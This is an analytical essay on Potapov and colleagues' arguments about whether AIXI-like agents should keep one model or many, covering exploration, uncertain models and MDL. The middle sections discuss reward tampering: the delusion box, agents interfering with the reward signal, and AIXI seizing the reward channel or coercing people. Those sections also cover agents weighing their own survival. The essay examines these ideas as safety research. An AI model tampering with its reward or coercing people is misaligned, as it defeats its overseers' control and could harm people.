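When the dispenser gave a reward every time, the MDL agent did significantly better than the averaging agent. Its list began with tiles near the starting point, so it checked those first. The averaging agent gave distant tiles a lot of weight and often went deep into the maze before it had finished searching nearby.

The agents differed in more than the number of models they used, so this isn't a clean test of one model against many. The MDL agent had a useful bias towards nearby tiles, while the averaging agent weighted its models equally instead of using Solomonoff's weights. The averaging agent could also plan only six steps ahead, which hurt it once it had ruled out most of the tiles within reach. Still, the result contradicts the idea that a single-model agent never looks for anything new. Each of the MDL agent's models placed a reward somewhere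 the agent had not been, so acting on the model meant exploring. The agent that Potapov and colleagues describe doesn't explore because its model predicts no reward from untried or disappointing actions.

The MDL agent failed in mazes with random rewards, according to *AIXIjs* (2017), a longer account of the same software. One would expect this from an agent that waits for a definite refutation, because if a dispenser gives a reward only some of the time, no number of empty visits to a tile can completely rule out that the dispenser is there.

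The averaging agent practically stopped exploring after about 150 steps, and in one larger maze it settled for a poor dispenser without finding the good one. The agent that drew its models at random usually did even worse, despite its better long-run guarantee. It would choose a tile, walk there and wait, and if the tile was more than six steps away, its planner could not find a route. Planning with one model takes less computation, however, and the gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time per move.

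### The delusion box

An agent that explores to earn more reward may also discover that it can tamper with the reward signal. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite everything it perceives, including its rewards. They argued that an agent that only maximises reward would use the box to show itself the highest reward all the time. Only an agent that sought knowledge behaved entirely as they wanted, because fabricated observations would teach it nothing about the world.

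Potapov and colleagues reply that a reward-seeking agent would also consider how long it will live. If it averages over many models, including some that predict a shorter life inside the box, its choice will depend on circumstances. For example, it might enter the box if it expected to die soon anyway. An agent with a single model would enter at once if that model predicted no danger.

This reply works only if the models that predict an early death have a lot of weight. Suppose the agent can earn 0.6 per step outside the box for 1,000 steps, or 1 per step inside, with a probability p that the box will cut its life to 100 steps. Entering is worth 1,000 − 900p on average and staying out is worth 600, so the agent stays out only if p is above 44%.

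Averaging doesn't always make the agent more cautious, either. If the agent earns only 0.5 per step outside, averaging keeps it out of the box only when the model that predicts early death there has a probability above about 56%. At 52%, the averaging agent enters, while an agent that trusts only the likelier model expects to die early and stays out. The reply gives the agent a reason to protect its life but no reason to care whether its observations are true, so an agent that could make the box safe would have no reason to stay out.

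Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that uncertainty can lead an agent to tamper with its reward signal. Suppose people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may consider two hypotheses about what counts, the state of the world or the sending of the reward. No observation can refute the second, because someone sent every reward the agent has received. A capable agent therefore has reason to test the hypotheses by interfering with the signal, and to keep interfering if that works.

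This is the lever example again, with tampering as the unfamiliar action that may give the maximum reward forever. If the agent can easily undo a failed attempt, the planning argument that Potapov and colleagues use to explain curiosity is also an argument for trying the box. Their reply works best when the box is hard to leave. Keeping many models gives an agent a reason to investigate, but doesn't limit it to investigating things its designers would approve of.

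### Building curiosity in

Elsewhere, Potapov was less confident that curiosity could be left to emerge. In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) accept that an agent may learn to seek knowledge if this helps it survive, but it has to stay alive until it has learned to do so. They suggest that designers could make curiosity part of what the agent values from the start, as an aid to survival, much as pain warns an animal of danger. The AGI-12 paper also allows that explicitly encouraging exploration may be a useful shortcut.

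*Cognitive Bias* also states that a single agent without specific prior knowledge cannot predict its own death, because it has never encountered death. This weakens the reply to the delusion box. AIXI's mixture does include models in which the box is fatal, but the agent has no experience of dying that would raise their weight, so its caution would have to come almost entirely from the prior.

A year later, in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) wrote that AIXI could find undesirable ways to maximise its reward, such as seizing the reward channel or forcing people to send it high values. They no longer considered curiosity a safe goal either. A curious agent might seek more computing power or try to protect its reward channel, and they thought this could lead to human extinction. They proposed that rewards should serve only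 to teach the agent which states of the world are valuable, so that it would eventually pursue those states rather than the rewards.

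## Uncertain models as a cheaper substitute for many models

Averaging forecasts takes almost no extra computing, but planning with many models takes much more. An agent choosing among five actions at each of the next six steps has 15,625 possible sequences to evaluate. With 1,000 models, it needs more than 15 million simulations for a single decision. Potapov and colleagues therefore propose merging similar models into sets and giving each set one short description, which they call an uncertain model.

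### The case for sharing a single model

Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov were partly answering Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das (2011), who argued in *Compression and Intelligence* that MML's single best model serves agents living among other agents better than Solomonoff's mixture does. They reasoned that to teach someone a concept, an agent must send a short description of it, separated from the particular cases it came from. For example, speakers who share the categories "dog" and "labrador" can talk about dogs without exchanging the height and weight of every dog they have met. Dowe and colleagues added that science typically explains the evidence with one theory rather than hundreds.

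Dowe and colleagues also think a large mixture is a wasteful way to predict a rival, since the rival has limited resources and probably acts on only one or a few models. This argument is less convincing, because the predictor doesn't know which model the rival is using. A player who can't tell whether an opponent is copying the last move or alternating needs to consider both possibilities, even if the opponent follows only one rule.

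Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov concede that an agent on its own would "clearly predict better" with the mixture, though perhaps only slightly, and that agents might share a small set of models. They report no experiment, but suggest building MML agents and comparing them, given equal resources, with a practical approximation of AIXI in social environments.

Potapov and colleagues agree that agents should send each other models without the noise, and that MML describes communication better than Solomonoff's theory does. They deny that an agent should therefore think with only one model, and they seem to be right. A doctor may tell a patient the most likely diagnosis while ordering tests for two others. Sometimes the listener also needs to know how uncertain the speaker is. "The lever pays 50% to 80% of the time" is hardly longer than "the lever pays 70% of the time", but covers a range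 of models.

MDL can also use many models instead of one. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the two-part code is only the simplest of the "universal codes" on which MDL theory rests. Others encode the data with a whole family of models, without first selecting one.

### From a list of models to a description of a set

The proposal starts by dividing all the programs that output x into separate sets Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Solomonoff's sum then becomes

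P(x) = Σᵢ Σ 2^(−l(q)), with the inner sum over all programs q in Qᵢ

This only changes the order of the terms. To save work, an agent could keep just the shortest program in each set:

P(x) ≥ Σᵢ 2^(−(shortest length in Qᵢ)) ≥ 2^(−K(x))

The middle quantity is at least as close to P(x) as the weight of the single shortest program is, but it can still give the wrong answer. Suppose one set contains eight 20-bit models that all predict rain, and another contains a single 18-bit model that predicts a dry day. Each 20-bit model has weight 2^(−20), and the 18-bit model has weight 2^(−18). If only the best model in each set counts, the dry-day set outweighs the rain set 4 to 1, and the probability of rain is 20%. If all the models count, the rain set weighs 2^(−17), twice as much as the dry-day set, and the probability of rain is 67%.

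Storing the total weight of the set with one of its members would fix this, since all eight make the same prediction. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) similarly groups programs that give the same output for every input in a fixed list, and adds up their weights. When the correct output for one of those inputs becomes known, the programs in a group are either all right or all wrong, so the method can update the group as a unit without losing information about those inputs.

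Potapov and colleagues want to merge models that make different predictions as well. They give no general method for choosing the sets, but work out the case where all the models in a set share a structure μ and differ only in their parameter values π and the noise δ they leave unexplained. The weight of the set is

Σ 2^(−l(q)) = 2^(−l(μ)) Σⱼ 2^(−l(πⱼ) − l(δⱼ))

Dividing each term of the sum on the right by the total gives one parameter setting's share of the weight. The agent can then summarise these shares instead of listing every model. If the parameters are numbers, it can store their average and spread. Otherwise it can record how often each symbol appears at each position in π.

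Suppose a lever has given a reward on 7 of 10 pulls, and nine models of it have equally long descriptions and payout rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Recording the ten results takes 8.8 bits with the 70% model, 10 bits with the 50% model and 11 bits with the 90% model. The 70% model therefore has the most weight, but only 29% of the total. The weighted average rate is 67%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, and these two numbers could replace 999 models as easily as nine.

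Such summaries can also mislead. If one model puts a buried object ten metres to the left and an equally likely model puts it ten metres to the right, the average position is in the middle, where neither model puts it. Recording symbols separately has a similar problem. If the data leave only the settings 00 and 11, equally weighted, each position contains 0 with probability one half. A summary that treats the positions as independent gives half the total weight to 01 and 10, which the data have ruled out.

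### What this adds to Bayesian averaging

The calculation is ordinary Bayesian statistics in another notation. The factor 2^(−l(π)) is the prior weight of a parameter setting, and 2^(−l(δ)) is the probability of the data under that setting. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product, and statisticians often summarise the result by its average and spread.

Potapov and colleagues attribute uncertainty to limited computing resources. With unlimited computing power, an agent could use every model and would not need a separate notion of uncertainty. When resources are limited, it has to compress its models, and uncertainty represents the ones it no longer lists individually. They want to develop this idea into a complete theory of uncertainty that also covers sets of models with different structures, but leave that to future work.

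Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove a related result in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, though they do not cite Potapov's paper. They show that Solomonoff's sum contains an approximation to the Bayesian average over the parameters of any computable model that meets certain technical conditions. They construct a single program that uses some random bits to pick a region of parameter values and others to generate data from the value at the region's centre, narrowing the region as the data grow. The probability that the program generates any given data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact Bayesian average. A family of models therefore adds its combined weight to Solomonoff's sum, reduced only by a constant factor that depends on the program's length.

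A family gains more weight when more of its parameter settings fit the data well. Troiani and Murfet measure this with a "learning coefficient", which is half the number of parameters in a regular model and can be smaller when different settings have nearly the same effect. If two families fit 1,000 observations equally well and have coefficients of 2 and 5, the weight guaranteed to the first is about a billion times larger, ignoring smaller terms. But Troiani and Murfet also describe a two-part code whose length has the same leading terms, so a well-designed description of a single model can achieve most of this benefit.

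### The experiment with a biased agent

An agent's predictions become less certain the further ahead it plans. Potapov and colleagues argue that an agent with very uncertain models cannot expect high rewards later, so actions that reduce its uncertainty will raise its average reward. It would then explore even if it kept only a few models.

They tried a simple form of this in their Markov environment by biasing the agent's estimated probabilities towards a uniform distribution. The biased agent tried more varied actions, while the unbiased one tended to exploit what it had already learned. The biased agent earned slightly less at first, but had "some chances" of overtaking the other in the long run. They give no numbers and don't say how strong the bias was or how many times they ran the test, so the experiment provides very little evidence of a long-term gain.

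One way to create such a bias is to count every possible result as if it had already happened once. A lever that failed on its only pull then has an estimated payout rate of 1/3 instead of 0. An agent that averages over all payout rates gets the same estimate, so this method predicts the next pull just as well with less computation.

A single biased probability isn't enough for planning. A lever that failed on its only pull and one that paid on 33 of 100 pulls both get an estimate of 1/3. But the first has a 25% chance of paying more than half the time, while the second has less than a 0.1% chance, so the first is far more worth exploring. An uncertain model that stored the spread as well as the average would capture this difference, but the paper's description of its experiment mentions only a bias in the probabilities.

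Potapov and colleagues hope that introducing uncertainty correctly will give an optimal solution to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. They underestimate how much computation planning requires. For each lever, the counts of successes and failures contain all the information from past pulls about its payout rate, so the models are easy to store. But after 20 pulls on ten levers, there are about 69 billion possible combinations of these counts, and exact planning requires working out how choices could lead to them. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found an efficient solution for independent levers with rewards discounted at a constant rate, but it does not extend to Markov environments in general.

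Even a perfect summary of a mixture of models would reflect the mixture's weights. AIXI can stop exploring too soon even though it keeps every model, so compressing its models would not fix that problem.

### Potapov's own practice

Potapov himself often used single models, even at the time. In *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, a paper in the same conference proceedings, Potapov and Rodionov (2012) replaced AIXI's mixture with its single best model "for the sake of simplicity". They described MDL as a rough approximation of algorithmic probability that could help with communication or save computation. They mainly wanted to make the search for a model feasible by dividing it into parts. A brute-force search for a 200-bit program has to check about 10^60 candidates, but only about ten million if the program can be found as ten independent 20-bit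 parts. However, *Cognitive Bias* repeated the call for uncertain models, saying that an agent should not simply reduce the number of models it uses.

In *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) searched for short programs that print given strings and chose one best program for each string. They wrote that Solomonoff's approach could give similar results. Yet for a string of 28 zeros, their search found several programs that differed in what they printed next. One stopped there, another printed one more zero, and a third printed two more. In *Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization* (2014), they based their approach to finding regularities across many strings on Kolmogorov complexity.

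*Optimization Framework with Minimum Description Length Principle for Probabilistic Programming*, by Potapov, Batishcheva and Rodionov (2015), is the clearest return to MDL. In probabilistic programming, a programmer writes a program that makes random choices, then looks for the choices that would explain the data. The usual methods estimate the probability of every answer. Potapov and his co-authors looked for one best answer because this can be much faster and is enough for many practical tasks. To prevent overfitting, their method automatically adds a penalty based on how improbable the random choices are.

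Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov acknowledged that their method gives less information. In one example, the program had to decide which of three centres, at −7, −2 and 10, had produced an observation at 4. The centres at −2 and 10 are equally far from 4, so a method that estimates probabilities gives each about 50%, while theirs returns one of the two at random.

They also used it to count blood cells by fitting circles to microscope images. In one image, the shortest description had four circles and took 12,687.3 bits, compared with 12,689.3 for five and 12,690.0 for six. MDL selects four circles, but weighting the three descriptions by 2^(−L) gives four only 71% of the weight, five 18% and six 11%. They attributed the small differences in length to cells that weren't perfectly round, since extra circles could cover the parts left over.

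Potapov and Rodionov (2018), in *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization*, defined induction broadly, to include both calculating the probabilities of all models and finding the most probable one. In all their experiments, they looked for a single best solution. They complained that work on probabilistic programming often focused on probabilities over all solutions and neglected search. This suggests that finding even one good model was the more urgent problem, though it doesn't refute the case for many models.

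### Other proposals that keep several models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that keeps a set of plausible models in order to act cautiously. The agent adds models to this set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a chosen threshold. It then judges each plan by the worst result that any model in the set predicts.

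Suppose the threshold is 95%, and two models have probabilities of 90% and 8%. The more likely one predicts a reward of 10 from an unfamiliar action and the other predicts 0, while both predict 5 from a familiar action. An agent that averages the predictions will try the unfamiliar action, but the pessimistic agent won't. Because keeping the second model discourages the pessimistic agent from exploring, Cohen and Hutter let it hand some decisions to a mentor, such as a human. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

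In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Both parts would represent uncertainty explicitly, so that the system does not become overconfident in one theory when others explain the data equally well.
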